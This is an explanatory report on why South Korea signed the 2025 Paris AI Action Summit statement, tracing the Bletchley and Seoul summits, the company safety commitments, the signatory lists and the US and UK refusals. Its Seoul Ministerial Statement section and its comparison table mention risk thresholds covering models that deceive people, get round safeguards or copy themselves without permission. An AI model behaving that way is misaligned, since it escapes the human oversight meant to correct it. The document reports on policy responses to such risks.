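# South Korea's signature of the Paris AI Action Summit statement (February 2025)

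## What South Korea had promoted as host of the 2024 Seoul summit

On 11 February 2025, at the close of the AI Action Summit in Paris, South Korea signed the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris statement). Fifty-seven other countries, including the Vatican, also signed it, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the text with the full list of signatories. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, Deutsche Welle).

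Britain and South Korea had co-hosted the previous summit less than nine months earlier. Both countries and the United States had endorsed every text that governments agreed there.

### The summits and their texts

Paris was the third in a series of intergovernmental summits on AI. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, mainly to discuss the dangers of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second on 21 and 22 May 2024, when leaders met by video and ministers met in Seoul. France, with India as co-chair, held the third on 10 and 11 February 2025, with a much broader agenda. A note to EU ambassadors, the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), listed five topics for Paris: AI for the public interest,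 the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The dangers discussed at Bletchley fit mainly under trust in AI.

All three summits produced non-binding texts, which state the signatories' political intentions but create no legal duties. The Council note classed the Paris statement as non-binding. Governments may still draft such texts carefully, because signing puts their position on public record and a conspicuous refusal has much the same effect. For the Paris statement, the European Commission needed the Council's authorisation to negotiate, took drafts to a working party of the member states on three dates in January 2025, and delivered the final version on 4 February, a week before the summit closed.

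The government texts of the three summits drew quite different groups of signatories:

| Text | Date | Signatories | South Korea | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU (New Zealand joined in October 2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, with its annex | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
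| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement | 11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Yes | No | No | Yes |

### South Korea at Bletchley Park

South Korea's science ministry left a fairly frank account of what its delegation did at the first summit, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023). In bilateral meetings with the EU, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore and several others, the delegation argued for minimal regulation, so that rules would not hold back the growth of the industry. The ministry described this as its line in the side meetings, which is weaker evidence than a speech to the full summit would be. (The delegation also used the trip to ask for support for Busan's bid to host the 2030 World Expo.)

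The science minister, Lee Jong-ho, also said that AI uses a great deal of electricity and that countries should develop low-power chips to limit consumption and carbon emissions. President Yoon Suk-yeol, who joined by video, presented South Korea's Digital Bill of Rights, a set of principles for the digital age built on freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. He also offered active support for a new international organisation under the United Nations.

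South Korea could consistently want both light rules for its own companies and a new international body, but the combination means that neither "pro-safety" nor "pro-industry" describes its position well, then or later. Nor did arguing for minimal regulation mean dissenting from the summit. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to governance. "Minimal" goes further than "proportionate", but a delegation could argue for minimal regulation and still sign a statement with that wording.

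South Korea also left Bletchley as co-host of the next meeting. The ministry then expected a "mini virtual summit" six months later to review the follow-up to Bletchley, but the meeting held in May 2024 was much larger.

### The Seoul Declaration and its three goals

Yoon and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, co-chaired the leaders' session by video on 21 May 2024. The leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, which has nine paragraphs. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces it with the summit's other government documents.

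The central idea of the Seoul Declaration is that AI safety, innovation and inclusivity are "interrelated goals" and that international discussions on governing AI should cover all three. On safety, the leaders supported a risk-based approach and the creation of AI safety institutes (public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks), and recognised that companies building frontier AI have a particular responsibility. On innovation, they wanted governance that helps an AI industry develop. Their aims for inclusivity were broader and included narrowing digital divides between and within countries, promoting linguistic and gender diversity, and bringing more countries and groups into the discussion.

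Yoon presented safety, innovation and inclusion as the three core values for AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*, a report on the leaders' session. He also stressed that heads of government had made the Seoul agreement, whereas ministers had made the one at Bletchley. His office credited Seoul with expanding the agenda beyond safety to include innovation and inclusion.

The Bletchley signatories had already written about inclusive AI, digital divides and the needs of developing countries, and had endorsed a pro-innovation approach. But their agenda for frontier AI listed two tasks, building a shared understanding of safety risks and developing policies in response to them. The Seoul summit gave innovation and inclusivity equal standing with safety. This suited the South Korean government, which had argued against heavy regulation six months earlier, and it brought the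 summit series closer to the broad programme that France would adopt.

The leaders attached an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), with the same eleven signatories. Under it, governments might share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor harms and safety incidents, build evaluations and datasets together, and make their testing methods compatible. The leaders hedged most of this with "may include" and "as appropriate". Their firmest common aim was an international network to speed up the science of AI safety, and a network of safety institutes met in San Francisco in November 2024.

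### The Seoul Ministerial Statement

The next day Lee and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, co-chaired a meeting of ministers at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul. The resulting Seoul Ministerial Statement is longer than the leaders' text and had broader support, from 27 countries and the EU. The additions included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. Korean news reports often give the figure as 28 countries, counting the EU as one.

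Some signatories seem not to have attended. The Korean news agency Yonhap reported that 19 countries, the United Nations and the European Commission took part, in a story carried by the Philippine News Agency as *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024). Chinese officials attended in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but China is not on the list of signatories.

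The ministers went into more detail on safety than the leaders did. They wrote about "thresholds", the points at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. They recognised that a model could reach such a point if it could meaningfully help non-state actors develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

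The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds and define the dangerous capabilities, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. The British press release described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. The wording just about supports that description, but the ministers promised only to work towards proposals, not to adopt any, and the Paris statement contains no thresholds.

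South Korea could most plausibly claim the passage on low-power chips as its own. In a paragraph on sustainability, the ministers encouraged companies to use resource-efficient models and inputs, "such as applying low-power AI chips", and to run environmentally friendly data centres. Lee had made the same case at Bletchley, and the science ministry told reporters that the statement included South Korea's vision for low-power chips. Lee argued for them on energy and environmental grounds. South Korea is also one of the world's main chip producers, so it is reasonable to suspect a commercial motive as well, although Lee did not state one.

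At the summit, the Korean minister Lee hoped to carry the results of Bletchley and Seoul on to France and create a "Seoul Effect", Asia Business Daily reported in *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*. The foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, argued that South Korea had offered a single direction that could harmonize the many international initiatives on AI.

### What the companies promised

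The same summit also produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are pledges by companies rather than governments. The British and South Korean governments secured the commitments and announced them on 21 May. Sixteen companies signed at the start, and the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* names them all. They included the best-known American developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Mistral AI from France and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Two of the sixteen, Naver and Samsung Electronics, are Korean. The Chinese company Zhipu.ai also signed, although the Chinese government did not sign the intergovernmental documents that week.

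The promises are voluntary, but some are fairly specific. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the time of the French summit. It also agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their lifecycle, including before release, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". It would explain how it planned to keep the risks below those thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. If it could not bring the risk down, it would not develop or deploy the model. The full text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets each company set its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that could include its home government.

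Governments and companies each had one piece of work due before the Paris summit. The companies completed part of theirs. By March 2025, four more companies had joined the original sixteen, and a total of twelve had published frontier safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Lee welcomed the commitments and said he was confident they would become best practice in the industry. The commitments fitted well with his ministry's argument at Bletchley, since companies would manage severe risks under rules they had written themselves. They are easy to confuse with the separate Seoul AI Business Pledge, which fourteen companies made on 22 May at a forum beside the summit. That pledge is a more general promise to develop AI responsibly and sustainably and to share the benefits.

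### Seoul in early 2025

Yoon had told the other leaders in May that South Korea would set up an AI safety institute. It opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, just south of Seoul, and the science ministry presented it as a follow-up to the summit. The institute studies risks such as misuse and loss of control, and takes part in the international network of safety institutes. Its first director, Kim Myuhng-joo, said it would support Korean companies "rather than working as a regulatory body" (The Korea Times, *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches*, 2024). He had already talked to European officials about how Korean firms entering the European market could win exemptions from regulation.

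The institute was small. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation* reported that it opened with eight staff, all on loan from the state research institute that houses it, and planned to have about 30. The British institute had about 130. Still, South Korea now had the kind of body the Seoul signatories had said they would support. In December its parliament also passed the AI Basic Act, a general law on AI.

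President Yoon, who had co-chaired the Seoul summit, had been suspended from office by the time of the Paris summit. He declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and it lasted about six hours. A first attempt to impeach him failed on 7 December, when his party boycotted the vote. Parliament impeached him on 14 December, which suspended his powers and made the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, acting president. On 27 December parliament impeached Han as well, and the finance minister, Choi Sang-mok, became the second acting president in two weeks (Reuters, *Who is Choi Sang-mok, South Korea's second acting president in weeks?*, 2024). Choi still held the post on 11 February 2025. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon on 4 April.

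The crisis damaged South Korean diplomacy. Even before the successful vote, The Korea Times' *South Korea's summit diplomacy paralyzed* (2024) described leader-level contacts as at a standstill, with efforts to arrange a meeting with Donald Trump and a possible visit by the Japanese prime minister both in doubt. Later in February, Choi skipped a meeting of G20 finance ministers in Cape Town. The Korea Times' *Concerns grow over absence of Korean financial leaders at global meeting* (2025) reported that a finance ministry official said Choi had weighed the meeting against his other tasks as acting president, but some diplomatic sources suspected a link to the American boycott of the meeting.

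The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, led the Paris delegation, as The Korea Times (2025) had reported he would a few days before the summit. The finance ministry official's explanation was about Cape Town and may not apply to Paris, since a science minister was an unsurprising choice for an AI summit. Lee, then science minister, had also represented South Korea in person at Bletchley, when Yoon was firmly in office and joined by video.

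## What South Korea signed in Paris and the reasons it gave

The French president's office released the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) on the summit's closing day. The statement has six numbered paragraphs and is about two pages long. Like the earlier summits' texts, it covers only civil uses of AI, as a footnote specifies.

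### Six priorities and three actions

Much of the statement concerns access to AI and its effects on society. The signatories affirmed six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides;
- ensuring that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- helping innovation thrive while avoiding market concentration;
- using AI in ways that benefit workers and labour markets;
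- making AI sustainable for people and the planet;
- strengthening international cooperation on governance.

"Safe" is one of seven adjectives in this list, whereas safety was one of three goals in the Seoul Declaration. The phrase about market concentration is the most pointed, but the signatories did not say which markets they meant or what anyone should do about them.

Three actions follow, and the most substantial is a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator". Its founders intend it to support public and private projects that serve the public interest, in areas such as data, model development, auditing, computing power and financing. South Korea is not among the nine founding members named in a footnote: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia.

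On energy, the signatories mostly recorded that they had discussed it. They also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency, whose head, Fatih Birol, announced that it would open on 10 April 2025, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations*. The signatories described their discussion as the first at a summit on AI and energy, which slightly overstates how new it was. South Korea's then science minister, Lee Jong-ho, had raised AI's electricity use at Bletchley, and the ministers in Seoul had written about energy-efficient AI.

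The action on jobs is the least detailed. The signatories recognised a need to learn more about AI's effects on work through a network of observatories, but they did not say when it would be set up or who would run it.

### What the signatories wrote about the UN and about safety

The paragraph on governance lists many subjects for "global reflection", from safety and innovation to human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. Its firmest part reaffirms a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel on AI. Governments had already made that commitment in the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024. South Korea could easily reaffirm it, since President Yoon had offered at Bletchley to support a new AI body under the UN.

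In the statement's next paragraph, the signatories credited South Korea by commending the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety". They also noted the voluntary commitments launched there. In diplomatic drafting, "commend" is praise, while "note" usually does little more than acknowledge that something exists. The signatories then promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see, and to continue work on transparency. They did not mention the dangers that ministers had described in Seoul nine months earlier, such as help with chemical or biological weapons and models that escape human oversight.

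The Korean delegation arrived in Paris to endorse a text that negotiators had nearly finished before the summit opened. A draft dated 7 February, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), differs from the final version in only a few places. The main change is in the paragraph on governance, where the draft said the signatories had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" and the final text has them only take note of discussions in international forums. It is unclear how much Seoul contributed to earlier drafts.

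### What signing committed South Korea to

Signing the non-binding text committed South Korea to very little. Much of the statement describes what the participants had already done or recognised as important. For the future, they promised to continue the work on information integrity and transparency, help start the two UN bodies, avoid duplicating other governance efforts, and follow up at later events such as a summit in Kigali and the 2025 World AI Conference. A government could keep most of these promises without changing what it already does. The text contains no budget, no reporting duty and no means of checking what a signatory does.

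South Korea was not among the nine founders of the public-interest platform, but this does not make its signature of the Paris statement a partial one, because signing and joining the platform were separate decisions. Italy's position shows the distinction. All EU member states approved the text in a written vote that closed on the evening of 6 February, but Italy added a reservation, which the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025) reproduces. Italy wanted to decide later whether to join the platform, because too few details about it were available, but it still signed the statement.

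### Why the number of signatories varies

South Korea is number 49 on every version of the list of signatories, but the versions differ in other ways. The first list the French presidency released has 73 entries. Estonia appears twice, at 15 and 16, so the 58 country entries cover only 57 countries. The other 15 entries are organisations, including the UN, UNESCO, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the AI company Hugging Face and the French university Sciences Po.

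The presidency's French version, the AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), corrects the list of signatories. It drops the duplicate entry for Estonia, adds Cambodia, and removes all the organisations except the European Union and the African Union Commission. That leaves 60 signatories: 58 countries, including 27 EU member states, and two organisations. The Prime Minister of Canada published the same list.

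Press reports gave different counts. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gave 58 countries, which matches the corrected list. The Asia Business Daily's *Adoption of 'Paris Declaration' Amid US-UK Absence* gave 60, apparently counting the two organisations as countries. VOV World (2025), a Vietnamese broadcaster, gave 61 countries, citing the French presidency, and Climate Action counted 63 signatories, consisting of 61 countries and the two organisations. Neither of the presidency's lists dated 11 February contains 61 countries. More governments may have joined afterwards, since Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* referred to "60 signatories so far".

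### Yoo Sang-im's two days in Paris

A week before the summit, Science Minister Yoo Sang-im said South Korea would propose there that it take over the leadership of the ten-member international network of AI safety institutes (Choonsik Yoo, *South Korea seeks to lead global AI safety institute network, minister says*, MLex, 4 February 2025). He wanted to involve the country more deeply in global debates on AI governance. The plan does not appear in the Korean press's account of what he did in Paris, and it is unclear whether he made the proposal there.

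Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, and Samsung Electronics' chief technical officer, Cheun Kyung-whoon, were also due to attend, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung, Naver executives to attend AI Action Summit in Paris next week* (2025). Naver and Samsung Electronics were the two Korean companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.

Yoo spoke on 10 February in a session called "Scaling a Competitive and Sustainable AI Ecosystem Worldwide". The other speakers included Kim Sang-hyup, director-general of the Global Green Growth Institute (GGGI); Lisa Su, who runs the American chip company AMD; and Aiman Ezzat, who runs the consulting firm Capgemini (GGGI, 2025).

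Yoo told the session that the world's AI systems already used about as much electricity as an entire country and that, according to some studies, their consumption would rise as much as tenfold. He does not seem to have named the country, and countries differ enormously in how much power they use. He said South Korea was responding by developing low-power, high-performance AI chips and the hardware and software to go with them. The government was working with private companies to use these chips in a planned National AI Computing Center.

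The Asia Business Daily's *Power Consumption May Increase Up to 10 Times with AI* connected the speech with the Jevons paradox. Jevons, a nineteenth-century British economist, observed that total consumption can rise when a technology becomes more efficient, because people use it more. The newspaper offered this as background to Yoo's concern, but it is also a problem for his solution, because better chips could cut the electricity needed for each task and still leave AI using more power overall. Su was more optimistic in the same session. She argued that sustainability and performance do not conflict, and said AMD planned to make its AI products 30 times more efficient within five years.

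Yoo also presented four domestic policies as South Korea's contribution to sustainable AI: the AI Basic Act, the computing centre, AI education from primary school to expert level, and a Digital Inclusion Act. He called for global cooperation on sustainable AI. The policies are broad enough that "sustainable" must have meant social and economic sustainability as well as energy use, as it does in the Paris statement.

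The rest of Yoo's reported programme was meetings with other governments, three of which the Asia Business Daily described in *At AI Summit, Korea Raises Low-Power Technology Issue*. Yoo and Lynn Parker, a senior White House science official, reviewed scientific cooperation between their countries and exchanged information on AI policy. He also met Singapore's digital minister and the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Those two meetings covered topics including joint technology development, mutual recognition of standards, and work under Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme.

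The newspaper did not report any discussion of the Paris statement in these meetings. The omission is most interesting in Parker's case, because her government was about to refuse to sign. But the report is brief, so the omission is weak evidence about what the two officials discussed.

### The reasons on record

No Korean official appears to have explained publicly why the government signed. The closest thing to an official reason is in the same Asia Business Daily report, which drew on a science ministry announcement of 11 February. According to the newspaper, the Paris statement "includes concrete implementation plans based on the values" of safety, innovation and inclusion that South Korea had presented at the Seoul summit. This could easily be read as the ministry's explanation that South Korea signed because the statement put those values into practice.

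The newspaper doesn't attribute this description of the statement to anyone, though. It credits the ministry with the news that Yoo had sought closer cooperation through his meetings, and it quotes Yoo on electricity. The same passage also describes "visible fractures" in the international community after the American and British refusals, which a ministry would be unlikely to write when announcing its own successes. The ministry may well have supplied the description, since reporters often borrow phrases from official releases and this one sounds like the Korean government's usual language. Even then, it would be a description of the statement rather than a reason for signing it.

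The description is also generous. The signatories wrote about safety, innovation and inclusion and praised the Seoul summit, but they did not present their priorities as an application of the three Seoul goals. "Concrete implementation plans" is a strong phrase for a platform with nine founders, an observatory at another organisation and a recognised need for a network.

The newspaper's separate report on the "Paris Declaration", its name for the Paris statement, did not quote any Korean official on the decision. MLex's *Focus of AI discussion shifting away from extreme-risk warnings* reported that a South Korean regulator, commenting on the summit that week, said discussion was moving away from warnings of extreme risk. The comment does not explain why South Korea signed.

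Some other governments were no more forthcoming. Australia at least announced its signature in its own notice, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), which described the statement as building on the work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. That argument suited South Korea better than Australia, because South Korea had hosted the Seoul summit.

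Anything further about South Korea's motives is inference, but some of it is fairly safe. Signing had almost no downside, and refusing would have meant rejecting a text that praised South Korea's own summit. The energy section also suited the government. Korean science ministers had promoted low-power chips at Bletchley, as the Ministry of Science and ICT recorded at the time, and again in Seoul and Paris. The signatories wanted to encourage investment in sustainable AI hardware and to showcase "energy-friendly AI innovation". South Korea had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and both government texts in Seoul, and may simply have seen no reason to stop, so it does not follow that it signed because of the chips.

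### The data-protection declaration

On the same day, South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, signed a separate declaration in Paris on AI and personal data, and the reasons for that one are on record. The commission and its French counterpart, CNIL, had organised an event with the OECD during the summit, where they signed the declaration with the regulators of Australia, Ireland and the United Kingdom, according to CNIL's *Data governance and AI* (2025). Haksoo Ko signed for the Korean commission and John Edwards for the British regulator.

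The regulators explained that people and businesses had an increasingly pressing need for answers and legal certainty about AI. They also wanted rules flexible enough to leave room for innovation. The full text, CNIL's *Joint statement on building trustworthy data governance frameworks* (2025), contains five commitments:

- to develop a shared understanding of when it is lawful to train AI on personal data, whether with consent or on another legal ground such as a company's legitimate interest;
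- to exchange information on safety measures that are proportionate to the risk and suited to the particular use;
- to monitor the technical and social effects of AI;
- to reduce legal uncertainty, for example through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new products under a regulator's supervision;
- to work more closely with the authorities for competition, consumer protection and intellectual property.

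The declaration is narrower than the Paris statement and closer to the daily work of its signatories, regulators who apply privacy law to the companies that train and use AI. Like the Paris statement, it does not settle when a company may train a model on personal data without consent. The regulators said only that they would try to reach a shared view.

Edwards's signature is consistent with the British government's refusal to sign the Paris statement, because he signed a different text and did so as head of the Information Commissioner's Office, which is independent of ministers. By the same reasoning, Ko's signature is poor evidence of why the Korean government signed the Paris statement. It does show that a Korean public body helped to organise an agreement, whereas on the Paris statement South Korea appears only in the list of signatories.

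The number of signatories to the declaration grew from five to twenty in September 2025, when the Global Privacy Assembly, a meeting of data-protection authorities, took place in Seoul, according to CNIL's *Joint Statement on Trustworthy Data Governance for AI* (2025). The new signatories included the authorities of Canada, Germany, Italy and New Zealand.

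## How the signature was read after the United States and United Kingdom refused

Commentators wrote a great deal about the two refusals and very little about South Korea's signature. Asia Business Daily's *Adoption of 'Paris Declaration' Amid US-UK Absence* described a three-way split between the United States, Europe and China, but did not discuss where South Korea stood or whether it was right to sign. Korean politicians had other AI issues to debate that week. The Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable AI model in January, and the government had not yet written the detailed rules for the AI Basic Act. Asia Business Daily's *Ruling and Opposition United by DeepSeek Shock* quoted an industry official who complained that parliament, the government and local authorities were causing confusion by all rushing out AI agendas.

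Korean editorials on the signature seem to be rare or nonexistent. The closest, Financial News' *While the U.S. Loosens AI Regulations, South Korea Remains Shackled* (July 2025), instead criticizes the AI Basic Act and calls for its fines to be suspended. So the arguments about signing come mostly from people discussing other countries, and some apply poorly to South Korea.

### Vance's speech and the missing American explanation

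The US vice president, JD Vance, addressed the summit on its closing day. He said he had not come to talk about AI safety, and added: "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he made four points:

- the United States would keep its AI technology the best in the world and be the partner of choice for other countries;
- excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off";
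- AI must stay free of ideological bias, and American AI must not become a tool of censorship;
- AI should create jobs and make workers more productive.

Vance asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI rather than strangle it. His examples of bad regulation were the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and its General Data Protection Regulation, whose compliance costs he said were crushing for smaller firms. He also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of risk-averse, European-style regulation.

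All this is an argument against heavy regulation, but not quite a reason for refusing to sign. Reuters reported that the United States did not immediately explain its refusal, and the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, reported that it declined to give its reasons. Other explanations are second-hand. Jersey Evening Post's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* mentioned reports that the Americans disliked words such as "open", "inclusive" and "sustainable". In *France’s AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, added multilateralism, diversity and the environment to the reported objections. These accounts are plausible, since the Paris statement regulates nothing and an objection to its vocabulary fits it much better than an objection to regulation does.

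### The British objections

The British government gave reasons for refusing and repeated them for months. On the day of the refusal, a spokesman for the prime minister said the declaration "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and failed to address "harder questions" about national security and the challenge AI poses to it. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) also reported that he denied Britain was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US."

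Members of the House of Lords asked for more detail. In a written answer on 26 February, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), the science minister, Lord Vallance, gave the same two objections and said that Britain agreed with "much of" the text. In April Baroness Kramer asked him which words the government had wanted to remove, and he offered to write to her with "the precise details", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). In July another minister, Twycross (2025), answered a similar question from a different peer by letter. She said that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, and repeated the two objections almost word for word, without identifying any passage that Britain wanted changed.

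It is hard to know how much weight to give Britain's stated objections. The security objection can't simply have been that the statement left out military AI, because Britain had signed the earlier summits' texts, which also covered only civil uses. Britain may have wanted the language on severe risks that ministers had agreed in Seoul, but its spokesmen did not say so. Benzinga's Korean-language report *밴스 부통령 과도한 규제가 업계 죽일 수도* quoted an unnamed British official who called the wording too restrictive, which is hard to reconcile with a complaint that the text was unclear and did too little.

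Some observers suspected that Britain had refused to sign in order to stay close to the United States. The Asia Business Daily repeated that interpretation, along with a Labour politician's remark to the BBC that Britain could not strategically leave the American sphere of influence. The suspicion is reasonable but unproven. The fact-checking charity Full Fact warned in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the government risked its "hard-won credibility" on safe and trustworthy AI.

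The Asia Business Daily reported to Korean readers that both countries had refused to sign because they saw the declaration as regulatory. That may be roughly right for the United States, but the official British complaint was closer to the opposite.

### Whether the objections applied to South Korea

Agreeing with Vance about regulation was no reason for South Korea to reject a non-binding text. Its delegation did have reason to sympathize with his speech, since the country is an American ally and had argued for minimal regulation at Bletchley. If his argument threatened anything South Korean, it was the AI Basic Act. According to Stimson Center's *South Korea’s Evolving AI Regulations*, parliament merged 19 bills over four years to produce that law, which is meant to make the country more competitive in AI and to deal with AI's social harms. Tech Policy Press' *South Korea May Regret Being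 First With New AI Law* said the country had caught an "AI safety bug" from hosting the Seoul summit. A government that had just passed a general AI law could hardly object that a page or two of principles was too regulatory.

The British objections fit South Korea better. South Korea had co-chaired the meeting where ministers planned to work out risk thresholds before the Paris summit, and it could fairly have asked what had happened to those thresholds. Several of its ministries were also blocking DeepSeek at the time because they were worried about their data. No Korean official seems to have raised either point publicly.

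Ko Hak-soo (also spelled Haksoo Ko), the head of South Korea's privacy regulator, told MLex that discussion had moved away from warnings of extreme risk and that support for innovation had dominated the summit. He welcomed the change, or at least did not regret it, and thought it had happened because more people were now familiar with AI services. Ko did not decide whether South Korea signed, but his remarks suggest that the British complaint would have found little support in Seoul.

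The other American allies are the best comparison. Japan, Canada and Australia all signed, and all three had joined the Seoul Declaration the year before. Eight of the ten countries behind that declaration signed in Paris, and the only two that did not were the United States and the United Kingdom. Of the 27 countries behind the Seoul Ministerial Statement, 21 signed. (Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are also missing from the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada, though hardly anyone remarked on it.)

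Australia and Canada, which share intelligence with the United States and the United Kingdom, also signed, and neither seems to have thought that signing would damage those relationships. Australia was on the summit's steering committee and in its working groups, according to its Department of Industry, Science and Resources. South Korea's signature therefore needs much less explanation than a refusal would have, and it is poor evidence that the country was drifting from Washington or choosing the European model over the American one.

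### Whether the signatories dropped what Seoul had begun

A more serious objection is that South Korea signed a text that abandoned the most important work of its own summit. The wording mostly supports this. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) has a six-paragraph section on safety and returns to severe risks in its closing section. The Paris statement has one paragraph on trust and safety, three sentences long.

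| Subject | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Paris statement |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Risks could be severe if a model can "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons | Nothing |
| Loss of human oversight | Risks could be severe if a model can deceive people, get round safeguards or copy itself without approval | Nothing |
| Thresholds for severe risk | A plan to identify them, with the ambition of having proposals ready before the Paris summit | Nothing |
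| Testing | Support for outside evaluation of frontier models; safety institutes to share methods and data | Nothing on frontier models; "audit" is one of the public-interest platform's areas |
| AI companies | Developers have a "particular responsibility" for safety | Signatories "note" the companies' voluntary commitments |
| Future work | More evidence on risks, and measures based on it | More work on information integrity and transparency |

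The ministers in Seoul had also looked forward to the final version of an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. The report, coordinated by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out a week before the Paris summit, but the Paris signatories did not mention it.

Caroli wrote that none of the companies that had published the safety frameworks promised in Seoul presented them at the summit, and that the companies showed new products instead. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, partly blamed the organisers, who had left follow-up on the companies' promises out of the programme.

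The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign the statement, which it considered vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity". RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* criticised the summit for "boosterism", and Torchio (2025) asked in the subtitle of *The Paris Summit* whether it was goodbye to global AI safety.

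The fullest defence came from eTrade for all, a partnership that promotes digital trade in developing countries. The author of its article conceded that the signatories had given safety "very weak recognition", but thought the change in focus since Bletchley was an improvement. Bletchley had concentrated on speculative, long-term risks, while governments in Paris turned to jobs, consumer protection, market concentration and the needs of poorer countries, which affect people now. More countries also had a say. Britain had capped its summit at about 100 people from 30 countries, by Caroli's account, while France invited more than 1,000 from over 100, which made consensus harder to reach.

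This is a good argument for adding subjects to the agenda, but a much weaker one for removing them. South Korea could argue for adding them with some conviction, because it had promoted innovation and inclusion alongside safety. The ministers' document from Seoul had covered biological weapons, digital divides and low-power chips, so a wide agenda evidently leaves room for severe risks. Work on jobs and market concentration cannot replace thresholds, because progress on those subjects does not make a dangerous model safer.

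A better defence of South Korea in particular is that France led the drafting, and a Korean refusal at the end would probably not have restored a single sentence, just as the British refusal did not. The Seoul texts also remained in place, and some of the work they began continued at the summit outside the statement. According to the Australian department, a "Trust in AI" track dealt with the safety institutes, the scientific report and the companies' commitments. The international network of safety institutes also held its second meeting there. South Korea can still be criticised, more narrowly, for signing without saying publicly that anything was missing, which it was well placed to do as the previous host.

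### The Chinese ambassador and DeepSeek

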